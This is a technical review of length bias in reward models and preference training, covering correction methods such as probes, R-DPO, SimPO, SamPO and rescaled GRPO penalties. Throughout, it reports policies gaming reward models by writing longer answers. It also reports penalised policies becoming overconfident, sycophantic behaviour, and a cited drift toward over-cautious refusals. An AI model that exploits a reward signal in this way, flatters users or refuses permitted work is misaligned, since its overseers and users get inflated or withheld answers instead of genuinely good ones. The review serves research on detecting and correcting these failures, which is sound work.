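A score can be uncorrelated with the verbosity rating and still correlate with length, because the rating is itself a prediction, the adjustment holds only for the dataset used to choose λ, and the weights vary by prompt. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* applied its length correction to ArmoRM's scores a year later, evidently without assuming that the adjustment had removed all dependence on length.

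### Removing a length direction

Fein and colleagues correct the hidden state that the reward head reads. They collect the hidden states of long and short responses, subtract the short average from the long average, and scale the result to length one. This gives a direction p, called a linear probe. The correction then removes the part of each hidden state h that lies along p:

corrected h = h − (p · h) p

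In a reward model with a linear head, this has a simple effect on the score:

corrected score = score − (w · p)(p · h)

The term p · h measures how strongly the response's hidden state resembles those of long responses, and w · p converts that measurement into points. This correction is also a subtraction, but it uses an internal feature instead of the token count. It adds no computation when the model runs, since replacing the head's weights w with w − (w · p)p gives the same scores.

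For the first probe, the researchers used the pairs of concise and verbose maths solutions from their test of length bias. The probe helped most of the newer models, which had penalised verbosity. The share of verbose correct solutions that outscored a wrong one rose from 56.2% to 75.5% for the AllenAI model and from 71.0% to 81.4% for the Skywork model based on Qwen3 8B. Accuracy on concise solutions changed by less than one percentage point for all four newer models. For the older DeBERTa model, accuracy on verbose solutions fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, about the same as its accuracy on concise ones. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

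The study's length correlations come from different probes and different ways of grouping responses, so comparing them requires care. The RewardBench 2 column below uses the probe built from edited maths solutions and pools all prompts. The AlpacaEval columns use a new probe, built from the two longest and two shortest of 64 responses to each of 293 prompts. The GSM8K columns use a probe fitted on 512 maths questions. For AlpacaEval and GSM8K, the correlations are within prompts held out from fitting, and the researchers also tried the locally weighted regression on both datasets. Each cell gives the correlation before and after correction.

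| Reward model | RewardBench 2, probe | AlpacaEval, probe | AlpacaEval, regression | GSM8K, probe | GSM8K, regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 0.611 → 0.067 | 0.168 → 0.005 | 0.168 → 0.048 | 0.297 → −0.005 | 0.297 → 0.015 |
| AllenAI Llama 3.1 8B | 0.369 → 0.441 | −0.061 → −0.011 | −0.061 → −0.099 | 0.030 → 0.001 | 0.030 → 0.146 |
| Skywork V2 Llama 3.1 8B | 0.267 → 0.305 | 0.134 → 0.087 | 0.134 → −0.065 | 0.022 → −0.007 | 0.022 → 0.112 |
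| Skywork V2 Qwen3 8B | 0.296 → 0.305 | 0.065 → 0.032 | 0.065 → −0.138 | −0.005 → −0.008 | −0.005 → 0.134 |
| Skywork V2 Qwen3 0.6B | 0.465 → 0.496 | 0.088 → 0.041 | 0.088 → −0.228 | −0.024 → −0.013 | −0.024 → 0.074 |

On RewardBench 2, the probe raised the correlation between response length and reward for all four newer models, though only the AllenAI model's rise was clearly larger than the statistical uncertainty. The researchers built the probe from maths solutions, on which these models penalised verbosity, so removing that penalty raises the scores of long responses. The correlations pooled over many prompts were already positive, so the correction moved them further from zero. For the Skywork model based on Llama, the published interval after correction, 0.256 to 0.298, doesn't contain the estimate of 0.305, so at least one of those figures must be wrong.

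Within prompts, the probes moved nine of the ten correlations closer to zero, and the tenth barely changed. The regression moved only three closer. As intended, it cut the average size of the pooled correlation on AlpacaEval from 0.316 to 0.037, but the average size within prompts rose from 0.103 to 0.116.

A pooled regression can make within-prompt bias worse because its slope combines differences between prompts with the effect of length. In the earlier example of three factual answers and three essays, scores fell by 0.01 points per token within each prompt, but the essays scored higher overall. The regression line through all six responses rises by about 0.014 points per token. Subtracting it makes the scores within each prompt fall by about 0.024 points per token, more than twice as steeply as before.

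Correcting the scores had a small effect on the chosen answers. When the reward models picked the best of 64 maths solutions, average accuracy was 62.1% with the original scores, 62.8% with the probe and 61.2% with the regression. Nearly all of the probe's gain came from DeBERTa. On AlpacaEval, answers chosen with the probe beat those chosen with the original scores for four reward models but lost for the AllenAI model, where their length-controlled win rate was 46.2%. The AlpacaEval probe compares naturally long answers with naturally short ones, so its direction may include useful detail as well as length.

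### Editing individual neurons

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* adjusts neuron activations inside the reward model, before it computes a score. The researchers ran 500 RewardBench examples through a reward model and recorded every neuron's activation at the last token. They computed each neuron's rank correlation with five surface features: length, wording overlap with the prompt, and the numbers of paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold passages. For each feature, they selected the neurons with the strongest positive and negative correlations. When the model scores a new response, the method replaces those neurons' activations with their median values from the 500 examples.

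The idea is to score both responses as if they had the same surface features. A search for the best settings on the same 500 examples set the number of edited neurons at about 21,500 in GRM (1.7% of the total) and 1,900 in FsfairX (0.085%). Most of the neurons linked to surface features were in early layers.

The method avoided the regression's large losses on RM-Bench's easy comparisons but corrected much less of the length bias. GRM's accuracy on the hard comparisons rose from 45.7% to 47.6%, while FsfairX's fell from 49.8% to 49.0%. When GRM chose the best and worst of five responses, the best was longer than the worst in 54.9% of cases before the edit and 51.7% after. For FsfairX, which had the stronger preference for length, the share stayed at about 63%. The regression lowered it to 42%, which suggests an overcorrection.

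Policies trained on the edited models' choices did slightly better on AlpacaEval in most cases. For FsfairX, this is weak evidence of less length bias, because its preference for long responses had not changed. The neurons are only correlated with length, so fixing them may also remove information about detail or structure.

### Choosing and fitting a correction

The choice of correction depends mainly on what the developer can obtain besides scores. With reliable labels, such as whether an answer is correct, it makes sense to estimate the length effect among equally good responses, as Li and colleagues did for the critic. Without labels, the developer can estimate this effect from pairs of original and padded responses. If the padded versions are no better but average 150 tokens longer and score 0.3 points higher, the bias is 0.2 points per 100 tokens. In the opening example, correcting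 for this bias gives A a score of 2.2 and B 2.0, so A ranks higher. A model may treat padding differently from natural length, so the edits should resemble the long answers it will score.

A developer with access to the hidden states can try a probe, which is the best-supported method for choosing among responses to one prompt. A developer with only scores and lengths can only fit a line or curve to them, with γ below 1 if longer answers are probably somewhat better. Neuron editing requires the most access and has the weakest results for length.

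The sample should contain several responses per prompt, written by the language model whose responses the reward model will score. Subtracting each prompt's average score and average length before fitting removes the differences between prompts that distorted the pooled regression. The subtraction is unnecessary for ranking language models that all answered the same prompts, a task where the pooled regression usually helped.

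A few hundred responses are usually enough for one curve. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, about 300 responses improved accuracy by 2.4 points, as much as about 3,000 did, while 60 gave only 1.3 points. The error of a fitted slope is roughly

standard error = scatter of scores around the line / (standard deviation of lengths × √n)

where n is the number of responses. If the scatter is 1 point and lengths vary by 100 tokens, 400 responses give an error of 0.05 points per 100 tokens. With 25 responses the error is 0.2, too large to tell a slope of 0.25 from one of 0.5.

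The same formula helps to decide whether to use one correction or several. Separate curves for types of prompt such as code, essays and factual questions are worth fitting if each type has a few hundred responses and the slopes differ by more than their errors. Otherwise a single curve fitted within prompts is safer, because a curve fitted to too few responses partly fits noise.

A correction also goes out of date. *Reward Bias Substitution* stresses that the measured slope depends on both the reward model and the sample, so it can change when the responses change even if the reward model does not. A new policy, prompt mix, chat template or length limit, or a shift in response length, is therefore a reason to refit. A curve fitted on responses of 100 to 400 tokens is not reliable for responses of 800. Li and colleagues fitted their correction once and kept it through more than 300 training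 steps, but refitted it for a run with a shorter length limit.

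## Training a language model against the score

Training a policy against a reward model can lengthen its responses a great deal even when the length bias is small.

### How a small bias grows

RLHF does not maximize the score alone. It subtracts a penalty, β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the model before training. The best policy under this objective has a known form, from which Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, start their own derivation:

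probability of a response ∝ reference probability × e^(score / β)

Suppose a reward model adds 0.2 points per 100 tokens. If two responses are equally good but one is 50 tokens longer, the longer one scores 0.1 higher, and the Bradley-Terry rule predicts that people would prefer it only 52.5% of the time. But with β at 0.04, the best policy multiplies the odds of writing the longer response instead of the shorter one by e^(0.1/0.04), or about 12.

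If the reference model's lengths follow a bell curve and quality is unrelated to length, the average length grows by

growth = bias per token × variance of length / β

With a standard deviation of 50 tokens, the increase is 0.002 × 2,500 / 0.04, or 125 tokens. A real training run may stop well short of the best policy, but by this formula even a very small preference for length can double the length of a 100-token answer.

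### The 2023 experiments

Singhal and colleagues measured this growth in 2023 in Llama 7B policies trained with PPO against the reward models for WebGPT, Stack and RLCD. To separate the effect of length on score from other effects, they grouped responses by length in 20-token ranges and compared each group's average score before and after training.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length, before → after | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
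| Total reward gain | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Gain at equal length | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share of the gain at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

On WebGPT, nearly all of the gain in score came from longer responses. Few WebGPT responses from before training were similar in length to those from after, so the researchers repeated the comparison with a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer. The shares of the gain not due to length were then 15%, 57% and 19%. Stack's 57% doesn't show that its reward model was less biased, because responses there started close to the length limit and had little room to grow. The comparison also counts any useful content that made an answer longer as a gain from length.

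The researchers then replaced the learned reward with one that ignores the text:

reward = 1 − |length / target length − 1|

The target lengths were 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. The table gives each method's win rate against the model before training, as judged by simulated annotators, and the average length of its outputs in tokens.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
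| PPO with the learned reward | 58%, 230 | 58%, 257 | 63%, 94 |
| PPO with the length reward | 56%, 118 | 59%, 252 | 64%, 98 |
| The same without a KL penalty | 53%, 167 | 58%, 248 | 51%, 163 |
| Longest of eight untrained responses | 48%, 141 | 57%, 249 | 52%, 117 |

The length reward did as well as the learned one on all three datasets, given that a two-point difference on 500 prompts is within chance. Picking the longest response did almost as well on Stack, but not on WebGPT or RLCD, even though the responses it picked were longer than the length-trained policy's. The annotators' preference for length therefore can't be the whole explanation. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty explains the difference. Repetitive filler is improbable under the original model, so a policy that must stay close to it may need to add descriptive text to reach the target length.

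### Which fixes kept learning

The same study tried four changes to PPO itself. One tripled the KL coefficient from 0.04 to 0.12. Another replaced any response more than 24 tokens above the starting average with a different one from the batch. Reward scaling subtracted a running average from the scores and divided by their running standard deviation. The last change added a length penalty:

new reward = reward + (1 − length / N) × standard deviation of the rewards

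where N was about the average length before training. Each cell below gives the average length and the win rate against ordinary PPO.

| Change | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary PPO) | 230, 50% | 257, 50% | 94, 50% |
| Reward scaling | 128, 49% | 249, 46% | 82, 41% |
| Higher KL coefficient | 120, 45% | 250, 45% | 97, 43% |
| Length penalty | Stopped learning | Stopped learning | 72, 44% |
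| Omitting long responses | 127, 48% | Stopped learning | Stopped learning |

"Stopped learning" means the reward did not rise during training. The length penalty was strong. With N at 100, a 230-token response lost 1.3 standard deviations of reward, while a 10-token response gained 0.9. The researchers also tried penalties that applied only above a threshold, and these failed in similar ways.

Reward scaling on WebGPT gave the best result, with nearly the same win rate at little more than half the length. But every policy that learned still wrote more than it had before training and earned less reward than with ordinary PPO. Tripling the KL coefficient should cut length growth to a third by the formula above. Instead, it cut growth from 130 tokens to 20 on WebGPT, from 54 to 47 on Stack, and not at all on RLCD. The researchers concluded that the reward model was the main source of the problem,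 which is why later work put so much effort into debiasing it.

### The implicit reward adds up over tokens

DPO has no separate reward model to debias. Its implicit reward is

r(x, y) = β × log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

where π is the policy, π_ref the reference model, and β a coefficient that controls how far the policy may move. A language model's probability for a response is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, so the logarithm turns into a sum:

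r(x, y) = β × sum over tokens of log(π(token) / π_ref(token))

with each probability conditional on the prompt and the earlier tokens. Suppose the policy makes every token about 5% more likely than the reference model does, a log-ratio of 0.05. With β at 0.1, a 100-token response earns 0.5 and a 300-token response earns 1.5. The Bradley-Terry rule then predicts a 73% preference for the longer response, although its tokens are no better on average.

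With a log-ratio of −0.05, the longer response would have an implicit reward of −1.5, lower than the shorter response's. The sign of the log-ratio depends partly on which model wrote the text. The expected log-ratio at each position is never negative for text from the policy, where it is a KL divergence, and never positive for text from the reference model. Longer responses from the policy therefore tend to have higher implicit rewards, even if the policy has learned nothing about length.

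Park and colleagues observed such a difference in a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. Length and implicit reward had little or no correlation on the preferred and rejected answers in the training datasets, but length explained 30 to 46% of the variance in the reward on the trained policy's own answers. They interpreted this as the policy exploiting the reward outside the data it was trained on. The arithmetic above would produce part of that correlation anyway, so the figure alone doesn't measure how much the policy had come to favour length. Still, testing an implicit reward only on dataset answers can miss its dependence on length.

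DPO did make answers longer. In Anthropic's dialogue data, preferred answers averaged 80 tokens and rejected ones 76, yet DPO policies wrote answers about twice as long as either. In Singhal and colleagues' experiments, DPO raised average length from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack and from 59 to 68 on RLCD. PPO raised it more in each case.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) attributes the growth in response length to DPO's gradient, which raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. If preferred responses are systematically longer, these updates encourage verbosity. The three best-known fixes each change a different part of the reward.

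### A length term in the loss

Park and colleagues' method, R-DPO, starts by subtracting α × length from the score in the RLHF objective. The best policy then becomes

probability of a response ∝ reference probability × e^((score − α × length) / β)

Solving for the score gives the implicit reward plus α × length, plus a constant for the prompt. The constant cancels when two responses are compared, which leaves the loss

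−log σ(implicit reward gap + α × (length of preferred − length of rejected))

The length term acts as a penalty on length, despite its plus sign. When the preferred response is longer, the term already accounts for part of the preference, so the policy learns less from the pair. With α at 0.01 and a preferred response 50 tokens longer than the rejected one, the weight on the pair at the start of training falls from 0.50 to 0.38. If the preferred response is 50 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.62.

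With GPT-4 as the judge, R-DPO shortened answers without a statistically significant change in win rate at the same β. Raising β can also shorten ordinary DPO's answers, but at equal average length, R-DPO's win rate was almost 20% better on dialogue and almost 15% better on summaries. In one dialogue run, ordinary DPO's answers nearly doubled in length in the first tenth of an epoch, when its win rate peaked. R-DPO kept improving for two epochs and ended with a higher win rate and answers little more than half as long.

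### Division by length

*SimPO* (2024) drops the reference model and uses the average log-probability per token as the reward. *RainbowPO* (2024), a later comparison of DPO variants, writes the loss in a form equivalent to

−log σ(β × average for preferred − β × average for rejected − γ)

where γ is a margin by which the preferred response should lead. Two responses with the same average get the same reward at any length. When the researchers removed parts of the method one at a time, removing the division by length did the most damage. The reward then correlated strongly with length, and in pairs where the preferred response was the shorter one, it got the lower reward.

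Averaging log-probabilities over tokens can still favor longer responses. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the first tokens of a response have much lower log-probabilities than later ones, since there is less context to predict them from. If the first 50 tokens average −1.0 and all later ones −0.5, a 100-token response averages −0.75 and a 300-token response about −0.58. With β at 2, the longer response scores 0.33 points higher.

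### Equal-sized samples of tokens

*Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) keeps DPO's sum but gives both responses the same number of terms. Its method, SamPO, randomly draws as many tokens from each response as the shorter one contains, then adds up their log-ratios. In the earlier example, it would use 100 of the longer response's 300 tokens, so both responses would get about 0.5.

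On average, this equals the mean log-ratio multiplied by the shorter length. SamPO is therefore close to averaging, with some random noise and a different scale. The researchers also tested an averaged version multiplied by the mean length of the two responses, and its length-controlled win rate was 14.5%, compared with 17.6% for SamPO. They attribute the gap to averaging hiding the variation between tokens, but the difference in scale is another possible cause.

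To isolate the effect of length in the data, the researchers trained a 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model on two sets of 27,000 pairs, one where the preferred response was always longer and one where it was always shorter. Ordinary DPO averaged 51.0 on five ability benchmarks after the first set and 40.6 after the second, while SamPO averaged 50.8 and 49.7. DPO's score probably fell so far because its reward is a sum over tokens. When every rejected response is longer, DPO can widen the reward gap by making all tokens less likely, which lowers the longer response's sum more.

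### How the repairs compare

Lu and colleagues also compared the three repairs. The first two columns give length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval, and the third gives an ordinary win rate against the starting model on Anthropic's dialogue data, judged by GPT-4. Each win rate is followed by the average length in tokens.

| Method | Tülu 2 13B | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Pythia 2.8B, dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
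| DPO | 15.0%, 372 | 23.2%, 422 | 74.5%, 250 |
| R-DPO | 13.4%, 250 | 27.4%, 377 | 69.0%, 246 |
| SimPO | 7.8%, 336 | 31.3%, 375 | 78.9%, 15 |
| SamPO | 17.6%, 339 | 32.0%, 375 | 82.8%, 113 |

SimPO overcorrected on dialogue, where its answers averaged 15 tokens. Its policy answered "Sure!" where the preferred answer in the data was "I'll give you the links.", and GPT-4 still favoured such answers overall. R-DPO's average length on dialogue, 246.28 tokens before rounding, exactly matches another method's in the same table, so it may be a copying error. SamPO did not always shorten answers. On Reddit summaries, it averaged 70 tokens, compared with 54 for DPO. In a separate test with a 72-billion-parameter model, human annotators found 78% of SamPO's answers acceptable, compared with 72% of DPO's.

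These results come from SamPO's own developers, but Xiao and colleagues later confirmed some of them. On a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, adding SamPO to DPO raised the length-controlled win rate from 12.9% to 22.4% and shortened the average response by 16%. Adding it to SimPO, which already divides by length, barely changed the win rate (20.0% to 19.6%). SimPO's answers were 13% longer than DPO's in this test, so dividing by length doesn't guarantee short answers.

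Xiao and colleagues' method, POET, cuts the longer response to the length of the shorter one before training. It reached 24.7% with DPO and 24.2% with SimPO. It works only if the better response is already better by the point of the cut, which isn't the case when the decisive part comes last, as in a maths answer. In one setting where the paired responses differed little in quality, POET lowered the win rate by 2.8 points.

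*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes another variant, which changes how the likelihood is computed. This variant cut output length by 10 to 40% while improving performance.

### EOS in a loss that covers every token

The loss for a standard reward model uses the model's output at only one token, normally EOS. DPO's loss uses a sum over every token in the response, with EOS weighted the same as the others. Through the EOS term, DPO trains the policy to stop where the preferred response ends and not to stop where the rejected one ends.

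The other tokens also affect stopping, because raising the probability of a word leaves less for EOS at the same position. This matters mainly at the ends of sentences, where the response could plausibly stop. A preferred response of 300 tokens, including EOS, has one term in favour of stopping and 299 in favour of continuing. If a length limit or a padding mask removes EOS, only terms in favour of continuing remain.

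Methods that correct for length bias treat the EOS term differently. R-DPO leaves it in the sum. SimPO divides it by the response's length, so EOS counts for a third as much in a 300-token response as in a 100-token one. If SamPO samples without replacement, it would always include the shorter response's EOS, but would include the EOS of a response three times as long in only a third of samples.

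POET truncates the longer response, which removes its EOS token unless the software adds a new one. If no new one is added and the preferred response is longer, only the rejected response still has an EOS token, and training lowers that token's probability.

### Implicit rewards depend on wording

The implicit reward has a further weakness that affects length tests. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained implicit reward models and models with a reward head from the same language models, on the same data and with the same loss. In one experiment, the preferred responses agreed with a statement and the rejected ones disagreed. Both kinds of model ranked the original responses perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the responses, the models with a head still ranked them all correctly, but the implicit ones were right only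 about 2% of the time.

They explain how a paraphrase can reverse the ranking. With a reward head, training on one response changes the score of another according to how similar their hidden states are, and hidden states largely reflect meaning. With an implicit reward, the change also depends on which tokens the two responses share, so raising the implicit reward of one response can lower that of its paraphrase.

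The gap was smaller on real preference data. After training on UltraFeedback, models with a head averaged 75.2% accuracy on new pairs from the same dataset, while implicit models averaged 64.6%. On paraphrased and translated responses, the figures were 66.5% and 60.2%. Implicit models did better on maths and code, with 72.0% against 62.1%.

Huang and colleagues suspected that implicit rewards are less accurate partly because their loss covers every token. Razin and colleagues also tested this by training reward heads on the hidden states of all the response's tokens, and found that using every token did not account for the gap in accuracy.

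They did not study length, but their result complicates any test that pads a response. Padding adds new words, and an implicit reward may change because of those particular words as well as the extra length. Using several differently worded versions of each padded response would help separate the two effects.

### Length penalties in online training

In online training, the policy generates new responses for the reward model to score, so it can keep finding longer ones that score well. A common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several responses to each prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

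Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, trained two Qwen3 models with plain GRPO and with their own method, group-relative reward rescaling. The table gives scores on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of difficult user questions, and win rates on AlpacaEval, each with the average response length in tokens. Only the AlpacaEval results are length-controlled.

| Model | Arena-Hard-Auto | AlpacaEval |
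|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 77.2, 1,171 | 50.2%, 778 |
| Qwen3-8B, plain GRPO | 90.6, 2,343 | 53.5%, 1,670 |
| Qwen3-8B, rescaling | 92.8, 1,178 | 55.8%, 765 |
| Qwen3-4B before training | 66.6, 1,139 | 40.1%, 737 |
| Qwen3-4B, plain GRPO | 85.8, 2,374 | 33.9%, 1,993 |
| Qwen3-4B, rescaling | 85.9, 1,377 | 44.1%, 859 |

Plain GRPO doubled the length of the answers. The reward model was Skywork V2 based on Llama 3.1 8B, whose within-prompt correlation with length was only 0.13 in Fein and colleagues' AlpacaEval test. Length can therefore still change in training when an audit finds only a weak correlation. For the smaller model, plain GRPO raised the Arena-Hard-Auto score by 19 points but lowered the length-controlled win rate by 6.

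The usual remedy subtracts an amount proportional to length from each reward, so a response can gain by being short whatever its quality. Rescaling divides instead:

new reward = reward / (1 + α × length / average length in the group)

Suppose a good answer earns a reward of 0.5 and is twice the average length, while a poor one earns 0.1 and is a fifth of the average length. Subtracting 0.3 × length / average length gives the good answer −0.10 and the poor one 0.04, so the poor answer scores higher. Dividing by 1 + 0.3 × length / average length instead gives 0.31 and 0.09, so the good answer scores higher. With division, a worthless answer with a reward of 0 stays at 0 however short it is.

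Li and colleagues found that subtracting a penalty quickly shortened responses and lowered the task reward at every strength they tested. This fits the failures Singhal and colleagues had with their length penalty in 2023.

Dividing a score by a length-based factor requires a meaningful zero, which raw Bradley-Terry scores lack. With α at 0.33, a raw score of −2 would become about −1.5 at average length and −1.2 at twice that length, so the longer response would get the higher reward. The researchers avoided this by subtracting the score of a reference response to the same prompt and applying the logistic function, which puts every reward between 0 and 1.

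α is 0.33 for maths and code, but only 0.00133 for chat. At the chat setting, doubling a response's length from the group average reduces its reward by about 0.1%. This small reduction can still matter because the logistic function flattens out for responses that score far above the reference, so their rewards differ very little.

Suppose one response of average length beats the reference by 5.0 points and another, twice as long, beats it by 5.2. Their rewards are 0.9933 and 0.9945 before the length penalty rescales them, and 0.9920 and 0.9919 after, so the shorter response gets the slightly higher reward. If they beat the reference by 0 and 0.2 points instead, their rewards are 0.50 and 0.55, and the penalty is far too small to change the order. The penalty therefore has little effect until the policy writes much better answers than the reference, which may explain why answers in the chat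 runs first grew longer and then shrank.

The researchers use a short trial run to choose the largest α at which a response with the group's top reward and average length almost always stays at or above the group's average after rescaling. With α at 1.0 in the maths experiments, answers became much shorter but improved less.

A fixed length limit did worse on hard problems than either plain GRPO or rescaling. On a set of competition maths questions, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 41.0 with plain GRPO, 34.8 with responses cut off at about 8,000 tokens during training, and 44.0 with rescaling. Rescaling also cut the average length from 12,885 tokens to 8,760.

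## Checking whether a length correction worked

A length correction can fail even if it brings the correlation between score and length close to zero. The corrected reward model may score answers that need to be long too low, the policy may start to exploit a different feature, or the correction may work on the test data but not on a new policy's responses.

### Answers that become too short

Some prompts call for longer answers than others. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Findings of NAACL 2025), Bu, Huo and colleagues expect users to want detail when they ask "Explain to me like I'm five", but consider a direct answer enough for a question about what makes garlic spicy. They argue that a correction that treats all prompts alike removes a legitimate preference along with the bias.

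One paper compares several reward models trained from Vicuna-7B on WebGPT: an ordinary model, one trained on length-balanced data, one with two heads, and one using the paper's own adaptive method. It calls a pair "length-sensitive" if people preferred the longer response and "length-neutral" if they preferred the shorter one. These labels depend only on which response people chose, not on the prompt, so the results amount to the split-accuracy test for length bias.

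| Reward model | Overall accuracy | Longer response preferred | Shorter response preferred | Average of the two groups | Rank correlation with length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 80.6% | 35.8% | 58.2% | 0.51 |
| Length-balanced | 59.1% | 55.7% | 62.8% | 59.2% | −0.11 |
| Two heads | 57.9% | 54.9% | 61.0% | 57.9% | −0.07 |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 61.5% | −0.02 |

Both uniform corrections lowered overall accuracy, by 3 and 4 points, and more than doubled the errors on pairs where people preferred the longer response. However, accuracy hardly changed when pairs where people preferred the longer response and pairs where they preferred the shorter one were weighted equally. Most of the lost accuracy therefore came from no longer using length as a cue, a loss that any successful correction causes.

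The trained policies provide stronger evidence of over-correction. Responses averaged 198 tokens before PPO, 261 after training against the ordinary reward model, and 125 after training against the length-balanced one. The judge, GPT-4o, preferred the 125-token policy in 25% of comparisons and the 261-token policy in 45%. The two-head policy averaged 206 tokens and nearly tied with the ordinary one, 28% to 31%.

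The adaptive method keeps the length head and adds a third output, computed from the prompt alone, that sets how much length should count:

score = quality score + weight for this prompt × length score

Suppose a detailed answer has a quality score of 1.0 and a length score of 2.0, and a brief one has 1.3 and 1.0. If the length score has a weight of 0.5, the detailed answer scores higher, 2.0 to 1.8. If the weight is 0.1, the brief answer scores higher, 1.4 to 1.2. The model learns the weights from the same preference pairs as its other parameters, and scoring takes 0.75% longer.

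The adaptive policy averaged 228 tokens and beat the ordinary one by 37% to 28%. The published win rates within each group are all multiples of 2%, which would fit 50 questions per group. If there were only 100 comparisons in total, the adaptive policy's 9-point lead could easily be chance, but the length-balanced policy's 20-point deficit probably isn't. In four further tests on other datasets and base models, the adaptive reward model was always more accurate than both uniform corrections, but less accurate than the ordinary model in three of them.

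Only one of the experiments compares different kinds of prompts. Bu and colleagues took questions from Reddit forums on academia, cooking, baking and legal advice, and measured how much each reward model's accuracy changed when they lengthened one answer and shortened the other. The adaptive model's sensitivity to length varied between forums roughly as the human ratings did, while the two-head model's sensitivity stayed low.

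If a correction makes answers worse, a developer can try weaker versions of it. *Reward Bias Substitution* recommends training a policy at each of several fractions of the full correction and plotting the quality of the answers. If any fraction produces better answers than no correction, the full correction was too strong. If none does, length carried information about quality, and a uniform correction is unsuitable.

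### Bias that moves to another feature

*Reward Bias Substitution* (May 2026) mainly argues that correcting one bias can shift a policy's behaviour onto another, such as a preference for a confident tone. Reward models usually have several biases, and the features involved tend to occur together. The researchers classify a correction by comparing a policy trained on the corrected scores with one trained on the original scores.

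| True quality | Other surface features unchanged | Another surface feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Over-correction | Harmful substitution |

A simplified model shows how the change comes about. Suppose the score is a sum of a bonus for length, a bonus for confidence and the true quality, and all the features follow bell curves. Removing the length bonus then changes the best policy's average confidence by

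change in confidence = −(correlation of length and confidence) × length bonus / β

with both features measured in standard deviations and the correlation taken over the reference model's responses. If longer responses hedge more, the correlation might be −0.4. With a length bonus of 0.1 and β at 0.1, confidence rises by 0.4 standard deviations.

This formula does not include the confidence bonus, so confidence can rise even if the reward model does not reward it. The rise may then only undo a fall caused by the length bonus, so it helps to compare the corrected policy with both the uncorrected policy and the model before training.

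The researchers tested the idea by training Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO for 600 steps against Skywork V2 based on Llama 3.1 8B. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens and ran each setting with four random seeds. TriviaQA asks factual questions with free-form answers, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test. Stated confidence is the probability the model gives that its TriviaQA answer is right.

| | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
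|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Correct answers abandoned under pushback | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

With the larger penalty, the policy became more confident and less accurate. Its stated confidence also became less useful for telling correct answers from wrong ones. The chance that a correct answer had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one fell from 0.72 to 0.65. The researchers call this harmful substitution. They cite earlier findings that reward models give higher scores to confident wording and lower scores to hedged answers, and they argue that a length penalty discourages hedging.

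The experiment clearly shows that a length penalty can do damage that a multiple-choice test does not detect. It is weaker evidence that the bias shifted from length to confidence. Accuracy fell by 15 points while confidence rose by only 4, so most of the added overconfidence came from the drop in accuracy. The researchers did not test whether the reward model scored this policy's confident answers higher, or whether the policy refused more questions.

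The penalty may also have been too large. Without it, training lengthened responses by only 12 tokens, partly because a limit of 256 tokens left little room for growth. With the larger penalty, training shortened them by 22 tokens. The researchers chose the penalties in advance instead of estimating them from the reward model's length bias, so the harm could have come from an oversized penalty as much as from removing a bias. Results also varied a lot between seeds, and the 95% interval for the accuracy of 0.41 runs from 0.29 to 0.52.

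Substitution did not appear under several conditions. Training without a penalty did not change confidence or accuracy, so reinforcement learning alone was not the cause. At a penalty of 4 points, the changes were within or close to the range expected by chance. Sycophancy, measured by how often the policy dropped a correct answer when the user questioned it, did not change significantly at either penalty, though the starting model was already so sycophantic that there was little room for an increase.

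In the simplified model, removing the length bonus does not change the other feature if that feature is uncorrelated with length in the reference model's responses. Simulations with 100,000 preference pairs confirmed this for a score that also had a curved length term. Removing the linear length bonus changed the other feature by 0.16 when the correlation was 0.5 and did not change it when the correlation was 0.

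Developers can measure such correlations before correcting for length. The researchers measured this for sycophancy in 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts. Other users had judged each poster to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the poster were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not. A length penalty could therefore favour endorsement, although the training experiment showed no clear sign of this.

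Published work rarely includes the measurements needed to detect substitution. The researchers surveyed 30 papers on correcting reward biases, and none tracked both answer quality and a stated set of other features in the trained policy's responses. Substitution could therefore have gone unnoticed, though the survey doesn't show that it happened. The researchers also cite a 2025 study in which policies trained with a length penalty drifted toward over-cautious refusals. That study gave examples but did not compare refusal rates with those of an unpenalized policy.

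### Corrections that fail on a new policy

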